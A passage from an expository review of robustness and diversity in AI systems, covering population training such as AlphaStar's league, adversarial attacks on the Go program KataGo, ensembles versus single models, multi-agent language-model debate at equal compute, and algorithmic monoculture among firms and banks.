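Hein and Bongard put the pairs, with no further training, into 12 new environments, including slopes, steps, ice, sand and wind. Single machines, which had travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground, travelled just over two. Pairs of different machines did best, both on average and in most environments, when they had weak connectors that had trained on different machines. These pairs had also travelled furthest on flat ground, so part of their lead existed before conditions changed. Pairs with stiff connectors did poorly.

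Pairs of different machines seem to benefit from more than the chance that one of the two suits the new ground. If that were the only benefit, a good connector would interfere as little as possible. But the connectors changed the weaker machine's movement more than the stronger one's. Connectors trained on different machines changed the weaker machine's movement more than connectors trained on clones did, while changing the stronger one's about as much. This measurement doesn't show whether each change was an improvement, but these pairs travelled much further than single machines did in the same environments.

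Hein and Bongard think training on different machines prepared the connectors for unexpected conditions. Two mismatched machines pull on a connector in many ways, so a gust of wind may push it into a state it has been in before. In the wind, connectors trained on clones entered about 48,000 states that had never come up in training, compared with 22,000 for those trained on different machines. The connectors trained on different machines entered fewer unfamiliar states in nine of the 12 environments.

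This explanation partly supports the view that a single learner can be robust. A connector is one small network, and its advantage came largely from varied training, much as random routes helped the taxi network. When Hein and Bongard moved these connectors to pairs of clones on flat ground, performance fell only slightly. But the variety in training came from separate machines. Each had its own body and controller, though the pair shared a goal and neither could act independently of the other.

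Hein and Bongard also chained together five, ten or 20 machines, using copies of the connectors they had already trained. The advantage of different machines over clones grew with the length of the chain. All the experiments used an idealised simulation with one task, and they note that real machines also face energy limits and other complications.

### Using the repertoire in time

A system that switches policies has to detect that conditions have changed. Cully's robot could detect a change in seconds because it measured its own speed. A bank may not discover that its lending model is out of date until borrowers default years later. A chess program that scores a drawn position as a win has no signal of the error before it moves.

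A more sensitive alarm also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a healthy robot checks its speed every second, and 1% of the readings are low by chance. If one low reading triggers a search, the robot will have a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If it waits for three low readings in a row, and the readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm at any given moment falls to one in a million, but the robot responds to a real fault two seconds later. That delay matters little for a walking robot, but it would matter a great deal for an aircraft.

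The system then has to find a policy that works. Cully's robot spent about eight seconds on each trial, so trying all 13,000 gaits would have taken about 30 hours. It needed only eight trials because similar gaits tend to succeed or fail together, so each result also helped predict how similar gaits would perform. A larger repertoire is more likely to contain a good policy, but it takes longer to search without a map of which policies are similar.

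Searching can also be dangerous. If every trial carried a 5% chance of destroying the robot, eight trials would destroy it 34% of the time and 16 trials 56% of the time. Hein and Bongard's machines avoid this problem because their connectors respond to the new ground as they meet it, so the machines have nothing to choose between.

Choosing the best stored policy doesn't help if they all fail. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions in a map are likely to have much in common, even when they behave differently. These similarities make it easier to find new solutions by combining existing ones, but they could also leave thousands of policies with the same weakness.

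Varying everything is impossible, because each added dimension multiplies the size of the map. With five values per dimension, six dimensions give 15,625 cells and ten give almost ten million. The choice of dimensions doesn't always have to be exact. Cully's robot recovered about as well when its gaits were described by six features drawn at random, though only from a list of 63 that the researchers had thought to measure.

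Automatic methods can also miss a dimension of behaviour. On another simulated two-legged robot, AutoQD found many ways to move the feet but neglected the upper joints, probably because shuffling was stable and easy to discover early. None of the policies that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis inspected took large steps. If that robot had to step over a log, its map might contain no policy that could do it, even with hundreds of ways to shuffle.

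## Does training in a population produce more robust agents?

A map of gaits covers only the kinds of variation that someone chose to measure or a program happened to find. Other agents can add unplanned variation, because each behaves differently and may change as it learns. Population training uses this variation by training several different policies alongside or against one another.

### Going round in circles

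The usual alternative is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against its current self. Suppose such a program learns rock-paper-scissors and starts by always playing rock. It learns to play paper, which beats rock, then scissors, which beats paper, and then rock again. Version 300 is as easy to beat as version 1, even though training seems to be going well because each version beats the one before it in every game.

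Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown published in 1951, breaks the cycle by keeping the old versions. At each step, the program learns the best reply to an opponent that picks uniformly at random from those versions. If the past versions are one rock and one paper, the best reply is paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. After the program adds a second paper, scissors does as well as paper. If the program switches whenever two replies tie, it next produces three scissors, three rocks and another paper. The first ten versions then contain four rocks, three papers and three scissors. With more steps, each share approaches a third, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average.

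The newest version of the agent still plays a single move, and an opponent who knows that move can beat it. Only the whole collection of versions is hard to exploit, so developers have to keep the collection or train one policy that can play the mixture of the versions' moves.

Fictitious play gives a weak early version as much weight as a strong recent one. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues published policy-space response oracles, a method that bases the weights on how the policies perform against each other. The trainers start with a few policies, play each against every other and record the average results in a table. They treat the table as a small game and calculate a mixture of the policies that none of them can beat on average. Then they train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, a step called the response oracle. They add the new policy to the table and repeat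 the process until they can't find a policy that beats the mixture.

If the table starts with only rock, the response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the safest mixture is all paper, so the response is scissors. With all three, the safest mixture is a third of each, and the process stops. In a large game, reinforcement learning is used to find the response and may miss the best one, so failing to find a winning policy doesn't prove that none exists.

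Both methods can run on one learner's stored checkpoints. They need a variety of opponents, but not separate decision-makers.

### A league of StarCraft players

The best-known use of these ideas is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it in a league because many of the game's strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

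The main agents were the players meant for matches against people. They played 35% of their training games against current main agents, 50% against frozen copies of all earlier players in the league, and 15% against past exploiters and former main agents they could no longer beat. Exploiters were players trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters tried to beat only the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that would defeat everyone. An exploiter could succeed with a trick that a sensible opponent would easily stop. The trainers regularly reset exploiters to a starting point learned from human games so that they would look for new tricks.

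When a main agent played past opponents, it met the difficult ones most often. If w is its chance of beating an opponent, Vinyals and colleagues made the probability of choosing that opponent proportional to

(1 − w)^p,

where p is a setting. With p = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A rare strategy that beats the agent therefore gets plenty of attention, whereas an equal mixture of hundreds of players would almost hide it.

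Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The final main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments on one map, the researchers compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column of the table shows each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
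|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong player that had forgotten how to beat some earlier versions of itself. Training equally against all past versions prevented much of this forgetting but made the agent much weaker, probably because it spent so many games on opponents it could already beat. Mixing the two approaches produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting.

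Main agents trained without exploiters had a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. This is good evidence that training against opponents with a different aim can make an agent more robust.

Human games contributed even more. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in opponent. With them it reached 1,540, because it started by imitating people, was penalised for straying too far from human play and was rewarded for following strategies drawn from human games. Much of the league's variety therefore came from people rather than from interaction between its agents.

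The ranking is also weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its human opponents couldn't study it and try the same trick repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it if they were able to do this.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, against an opponent that could study it. KataGo had learned by self-play and was far better than any human. Go players place stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

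There were reasons to expect an agent trained by self-play to be hard to exploit. In theory, idealised forms of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that cycles become rare in games like Go as players improve.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's responses but could not see its parameters. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the whole ring. Searching more positions helped KataGo only partly, since the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

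The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beat professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors cycle again, in a program whose trainers had every reason to think it was only getting stronger. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. It also worked on other organisations' Go programs, so the weakness was shared by programs with separate parameters.

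*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three repairs. KataGo's developers had already tried one, starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that beat it with a variant of the attack. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account from the research institute FAR.AI, the new attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it searched 65,536. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. After the developers added examples of both attacks, another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions.

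The researchers then ran an arms race of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained a defender partly against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker further against the new defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, started from an early version that did not yet use rings, also discovered a ring attack. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race had given the defender some protection.

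The two sides of this small population had separate parameters and opposed objectives, yet they did not produce enough variety. Each attacker continued from the previous one, and all of them used ring attacks. People could barely see the differences between these attacks, but the defender had to learn each one almost from scratch.

The remaining repair replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against the new program when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program can match top human players with half that much searching. The original attacker, which had never played the new program, still won 2.5% of games when the program searched only 512 positions per move.

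Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may never expose a shared error. They suggest that response oracles might find such attacks and train agents to resist them, but they did not test this in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the original attack as an example of how vulnerable agents trained against one another can be. It is still unclear whether a varied league would have protected KataGo.

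### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperating agents have a related problem. Two agents that always train together can settle on habits that no other agent shares, such as always leaving a dish on the left-hand counter. They then work well with each other but badly with new partners.

In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained several partners for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Each partner started from a different random point, and the researchers kept early, less skilled copies as well as the finished ones. They then trained a new agent with the whole collection. It worked better with people than an agent that had trained only with itself.

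The partners have to differ in the responses they require from the agent. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two players who earn a reward only if they go to the same landmark. If ten partners take ten different routes to landmark A, the best response to all of them is still to go to A, so an agent trained with them will go there even when a new partner heads for B. Two partners, one for each landmark, would teach it more, because it would have to watch where its partner was going.

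Rahman and colleagues measure variety among training partners by results rather than movements. Their method selects partners that do well with an agent trained for them and badly with agents trained for the others. In their experiments, these partners prepared an agent for competent strangers better than partners chosen to move or act differently.

Agents may learn some of the same skills from training in varied environments as from training with varied partners. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of computer-generated cooking layouts. A routine that depends on the left-hand counter fails in a kitchen without one, so the agents had to learn more general ways of working together. They cooperated well with new partners, including people, on layouts they had not seen.

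### More levels or more players

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied both the environments and the players in four simple games: a two-player version of Overcooked, team matches of Capture the Flag, a traffic game in which players try not to collide, and an apple-picking game in which greedy players prevent the fruit from growing back.

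To study the effect of varied levels, the researchers trained agents that played only with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, performance on new levels improved as the number of training levels rose, and the gap between familiar and new levels almost disappeared at around 1,000 training levels. The extra variety sometimes lowered performance on familiar levels. In Capture the Flag, agents trained on 100 levels had a rating of 1,245 on a familiar level, compared with 1,124 for those trained on 10,000. On new levels, the agents trained on 10,000 levels did better, with a rating of 1,369 compared with 1,248.

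To study variety among players, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents on a single level. For Capture the Flag, they also trained a population of 16. They measured variety as the chance that two agents from the same population would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game, although nothing in the training rewarded variety.

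That variety helped in only two games. In Capture the Flag, an agent trained alone had a rating of 751, compared with 936 in a population of two and 1,123 in a population of eight, but a population of 16 added only 22 points more. Larger populations also did better in Overcooked. In the traffic and apple games, agents from populations of eight earned no more than agents trained alone, possibly because a driver can avoid most other drivers in much the same way, whereas a cook has to adjust to whether a partner is fetching tomatoes or waiting at the pot.

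The two sets of experiments tested different skills. Agents trained on many levels faced unfamiliar levels, while agents trained in populations faced unfamiliar players on a level they knew. The results therefore don't show that training on many levels prepares agents for unfamiliar players better than training in a population does.

The experiments by McKee and colleagues do offer some support for Jha's approach. When they paired cooks from different training groups on new levels, cooks that had trained on more levels did better, even though they had only ever trained with copies of themselves. But no population in the main comparison trained on many levels, so we don't know how much extra partners would help once the levels are varied.

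### Evolving on changing ground

Researchers can use evolutionary experiments to compare variety within a population directly with robustness. One method, POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), pairs each environment in a collection with an agent that learns to cope with it. It alters the environments to make new ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tests every agent in every environment, and replaces an environment's agent with a copy of another if the other does better.

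Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, used POET to evolve the bodies and controllers of simulated two-legged robots. For comparison, they evolved a second group on flat ground only and a third in a fixed rotation of flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs. In the rotation, the terrain changed every five generations and the obstacles grew harder as the robots improved. Every run had the same number of evaluations.

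When the researchers put the robots on new terrain without further evolution, those from the rotation did best on the hardest ground, although their bodies were the least varied of the three groups and POET's were the most varied. A robot that failed in any of the five environments would soon leave no descendants, so the survivors were careful walkers of a similar type. This lowered their scores on flat ground.

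POET's robots did better on terrain similar to what they had evolved on. Stensby and colleagues note that limited computing time kept POET from producing very difficult environments, so a longer run might have changed the result. The test also measured only resistance, since the robots didn't go on evolving after the change. A wide variety of bodies might be more useful if they did.

How often conditions change during training also affects robustness. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved controllers for a cart that balances two poles while the slope and friction of the ground vary. They tested each controller in 1,000 random conditions. Controllers did best when the training conditions had changed every 10 to 200 generations, and worse when conditions had never changed or had changed every generation.

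The likely explanation is that a change gives new mutations a chance to be useful, but selection needs time under the new conditions to act on them. Testing each controller in more conditions did not make up for keeping the set of conditions fixed.

Milano and colleagues argue that variety within a population clearly matters for adapting quickly after a change, but not necessarily for coping with the change immediately. This fits the robot results, in which the least varied group coped best with sudden hard terrain.

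### What other players add

From a learner's point of view, other players are part of its environment, so a designer could in principle replace them with a long list of situations, but the designer would have to know which situations to list. If a flaw shows up in one random game in a billion, a learner that plays ten million random games has a 1% chance of encountering it. An opponent rewarded for winning can work towards the flaw, because it does better in games that come close to exposing it.

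An opponent trained to find an agent's weaknesses needs its own objective. If AlphaStar's league had kept players for their all-round strength, it would have dropped its exploiters. A single company can run both the agent and its opponent, so they don't need separate owners.

A program can also search for a learner's weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find settings where a trained agent makes mistakes. Another method, MAESTRO, chooses environments and opponents together, because an opponent may be harmless in an open field but dangerous in a maze.

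Training in varied surroundings is usually enough when the expected change is ice, a slope or a new floor plan, because these don't react to what the agent does. Training in a population helps more when the agent will meet opponents who look for its mistakes, or partners who each need a different response. The population still has to include the right kinds of player. If every cook in training fetches the tomatoes, the agent may learn to wait at the pot, and it will then fail to make soup with a partner who also waits.

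## Does a group beat one model at the same cost?

Every extra player in a training population uses computing power, and so does every extra model that helps answer a question. A group may therefore beat one model only because it used more computing power. A fair comparison gives both sides the same data, total computing power and number of attempts.

A group can look better than one model just because it gets more attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so five copies trying once each will easily beat one copy trying once. Extra data has a similar effect, and may have helped the separate firms in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations.

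Debates between language models cost more than the number of agents suggests, because each agent also reads what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that these models read and write. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), the cost is 15 + 20, or 35 answers. A fair opponent for this debate is one model that answers 35 times and takes a vote.

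Whether debate comes out ahead can depend on what it is compared with. Choi and colleagues (2025) tested debates among five copies of a model, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged their results over 14 combinations of model and test. The debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, took less compute and was right 74.7% of the time.

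The same paper re-examines nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single answer from one model, and the study also reported a result for one model sampled several times. In 53 of these, the group did no better than the model sampled several times. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. The proportion may be lower in other studies, because six of the nine were designed to question the value of groups.

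### When averaging helps

The earlier example of averaging two experts' predictions was a case of a general identity for numerical predictions, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the 1990s. It is called the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) derives it in a few lines. Each member's error is the error of the mean plus the member's own distance from the mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which vanishes on averaging because the distances from the mean add up to zero.

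Suppose the true value is 20 and two models predict 16 and 22. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The mean of their predictions is 19, so its squared error is only 1, lower than either model's own. This equals the average squared error of 10 minus the variance of the two predictions, which is 9.

Now suppose they predict 19 and 13. The spread is still 9, but the squared errors are 1 and 49, which average 25, so the squared error of the mean is 25 − 9 = 16. The mean still beats the average member, but anyone who knew which model was better should have used it alone. A mixture beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the gap between the average squared error and the best member's squared error.

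*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that Wood and colleagues extended the identity in 2023 to other measures of error, including a common score for probability forecasts. The identity doesn't apply to votes. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) warns that when models choose between categories, the group's error can exceed the average error of its members.

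The identity also leaves out cost, because it compares the whole group with one average member. To tell whether the group is worth its price, we have to compare it with the best single model the same money could buy.

### Several networks or one larger one

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks, each trained separately on the same data from a different random starting point. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of networks. In early experiments, using five networks clearly improved results, and using more than ten added little further improvement.

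Researchers had reported that deep ensembles perform unusually well when the data change, and many credited the diversity of their members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* The changed data included new photographs of the same kinds of object, images from a different source, and images with added blur or fog.

They first plotted the accuracy of many single networks on familiar images against their accuracy on changed ones. The points lay close to a line, so a network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicted its accuracy on changed ones. Ensembles fell on almost the same line, even when they combined different types of network. If diversity gave ensembles special protection, they would have done better on changed images than the line predicts.

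In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single larger network had the same average error, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on changed ones. Compared with one small network, they also tended to make better predictions on the same images. Combining small networks improved robustness, but using one larger network improved it just as much.

Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models of the same accuracy, rather than the same cost. They note that a large network often performs about as well as an ensemble with a similar total number of parameters, but that training one to match an ensemble isn't always easy. The result counts against the idea that separate parameters are enough for robustness. The members of each ensemble learned from the same images, so the experiment couldn't show what separate data would add.

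### One good model or a mixture

Researchers have since made similar comparisons with language models. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using different models consistently gave better results.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the six different models with six samples from the best one and kept the same aggregator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each response with a reference answer, the mixture won 59.1% of the comparisons and the repeated samples won 65.7%. On its own, the best model won 53.1%, and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%. Both groups supplied six answers, but their costs were not exactly equal because the models differ in size.

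The two predictors show why this can happen. Adding a weaker model increases the spread, but it may increase the average error by more. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, using about 70 groups on each. They fitted the equation

score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ,

where quality is the average accuracy of the members and diversity measures how much their answers differ. Both are in standard deviations, so that α and β are comparable. In mathematics, α was 4.7 and β was 2.8. Both mattered on all three tests, but quality always mattered more.

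Adding a second model to 30 samples from a first raised accuracy by about two percentage points when the two models were of similar quality, but lowered it by more than one and a half points when the second was five points worse.

Mixtures did best when nobody knew which skill a question would require. Li and colleagues combined the three tests without indicating which test each question came from. Six samples from the model with the best overall average scored 59.7%, and two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, the higher scoring 60.0%. Choosing the right specialist for each test and sampling it repeatedly scored 62.7% with the same aggregator. A mixture can therefore help when the user doesn't know which model to use, but the gain here was at most 0.3 percentage points.

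### Which tasks suit a group

These tests require a single answer, but agents often have to search, use tools and respond to what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with groups on six tasks that involve this kind of work. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one of the tasks, one of nine models and one of five ways of arranging agents.

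One arrangement was a single agent. In the others, agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or both reported to a coordinator and debated. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much the best and worst group arrangements changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
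| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft task, by contrast, is a sequence of steps, such as finding a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. Groups there gave some agents needless jobs, like checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and spent much of their effort on messages.

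Groups also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues treat this as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect after accounting for having only six tasks, and the office tasks don't fit the pattern.

In the study, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, groups with a coordinator 53.7% and independent groups 63.0%. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator, which could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. These amplification figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the share of tasks that failed. The system also joined the independent agents' answers together without a vote, so their poor results are weak evidence of how well independent attempts followed by a vote would do.

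It is unclear whether the groups and the single agent used the same amount of computing. Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same total number of tokens, but they also describe the groups as using 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget. If the groups did use more, the extra computing may explain some of their gain in financial analysis, and their losses in planning are stronger evidence against using groups for that task.

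Groups did little or no better when they mixed different models. In 13 further configurations on web research, coordinated groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed-model debates scored 2 points higher, a gain the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

### Equal budgets for reasoning

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent and the groups had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and debate, the best kind of group, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap almost closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and agents with different roles at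 42.3%. Groups were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, where the models could barely reason.

They give a theoretical reason to expect this. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the set of messages that a group derives from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't create it. The argument assumes that one agent can make full use of everything it sees. It also assumes that the messages draw on nothing else, so it doesn't cover agents that have learned different things in training.

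Two other comparisons also found no advantage for a group. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team did about as well as one agent with the same number of model calls, and still only tied when the team had two to three times the computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate among five copies of a small model on multiple-choice questions. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 samples used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. All five debaters finished by agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

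Adding a different model made the errors less alike but improved voting by only 0.3 percentage points.

Another of his experiments gave each agent different evidence. Every agent saw clues that favoured the wrong candidate, along with two of the six clues that favoured the right one. The agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time by debating and 1.0% of the time by voting, with nearly the same number of tokens. Guessing among the four candidates would have scored 25%. One agent with all the clues scored 92.5% using about a thirtieth of the tokens, so there is little reason to divide the evidence if one agent can receive all of it.

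### When the conditions change

Li, Kim and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured ordinary accuracy, so their experiments can't show whether a group would lose less accuracy than one model when conditions change. Abe and colleagues tested changed conditions, and so did Tran and Kiela in one experiment, where they damaged the text the models received.

One study compared a single agent with a group that divided each question into steps, using one language model with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when 30% of the text was replaced with random words, but the group was clearly ahead at 70%. The group also did better when 70% of the text was replaced with a mask symbol, though the single agent was slightly ahead when the same share was deleted. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead but didn't remove it.

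Tran and Kiela suggest that working in steps helps filter out misleading text. But every member of the group was the same model, so one owner could get this benefit by changing how the model works through a question. Neither this experiment nor the one with changed images let the systems learn after the change, so both measured resistance to the change rather than recovery from it.

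## Do separate agents stay different when copying pays?

Agents that start out different can end up as alike as copies if they all find that the same method works best, much as competing American seed companies came to sell corn with the same weakness.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if conditions never change. In its model, firms take turns, in random order, hiring their highest-ranked remaining candidate from one pool. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own evaluators.

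Suppose two firms each hire one person from hundreds of applicants. One applicant is worth 100 to either firm and the rest are worth nothing. Each firm's manager has a 50% chance of ranking the good applicant first, independently of the other manager, and the algorithm has a 70% chance. Otherwise, the good applicant ends up far down the list.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 expects | Firm 2 expects | Total |
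|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Algorithm | Manager | 52.5 | 32.5 | 85 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm than with a manager, whatever its rival does. It gets 52.5 instead of 37.5 if the rival uses a manager, and 35 instead of 32.5 if the rival uses the algorithm. So both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 35, down from 37.5. With the shared algorithm, the firms have only one chance to spot the good applicant, instead of the two they had with separate managers.

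If one firm went back to its manager, its rival would gain 17.5 and the firm itself would lose 2.5. The total would rise by 15, but the firm has no reason to switch unless somebody pays it to.

In this example, the firms end up worse off than with two managers only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below 67%, one firm does better by keeping its manager, so the firms stay different. Above 75%, two firms that share the algorithm do better than two with managers, though one firm with the algorithm and one with a manager would do better still.

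Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' own evaluators that leaves both firms worse off when both use it. One condition is that the second firm to hire does better when the first uses a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. Some standard models of ranking meet these conditions. In one that doesn't, sharing a ranking has no effect, and in another a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

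The calculated losses were small enough that they could continue for years without anyone noticing. With two firms and three candidates, the firms did about 4% worse with the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) work out how large the loss can get. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) They divide the best total the firms could achieve by the total when no firm can gain by changing its own choice. In the example, this gives 85/70, or about 1.2. They prove that the ratio never exceeds 2, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings.

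The proof compares the candidates the firms would hire under the best arrangement with those they actually hire. If other firms have already taken candidates worth at least half the best total, the actual total is at least half the best. Otherwise, more than half the value of the best arrangement's hires is still available when each firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use under the best arrangement, and the resulting hires would together be worth more than half the best total. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms already get at least that much.

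A ratio close to 2 is possible. Suppose one applicant is worth 100, another 30 and hundreds of others nothing, and the two firms can choose between two shared rankings. Ranking A always puts the best applicant first and the rest in random order. Ranking B puts the two good applicants in the top two places, in random order. If both firms use A, they hire the best applicant and almost certainly a worthless one, for an average of 50 each. If both use B, they hire both good applicants, for an average of 65 each. But a firm that switches to B alone averages only 47.5, so both stay with A. With more firms, the second applicant can be worth nearly as much as the best without any firm gaining by switching alone, and the ratio approaches 2. The firms share a ranking whether they all use A or all use B, so the loss comes from selfish choice rather than from sharing a ranking.

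The bound assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, an assumption that biased rankings can violate. The bound rises to about 2.2 if the right order can be as little as 90% as likely as the wrong one, and to 5 if it can be as little as half as likely. If rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

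Kleinberg and colleagues' result still allows the firms to lose half of what they could have had, though the researchers consider it reassuring. The result also covers only the sum of the firms' average results, so it leaves out any extra harm from several firms failing at once.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

For banks, that extra harm may be the largest part of the damage, because an economy can absorb the failure of one bank much more easily than the failure of many. In 2011 Nicholas Beale, Robert May and colleagues modelled the conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the whole system. Each bank is safest when it spreads its money across all the assets, but if every bank does this, they all hold the same portfolio and fail together.

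Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing half its value and a 2% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 30% of its money.

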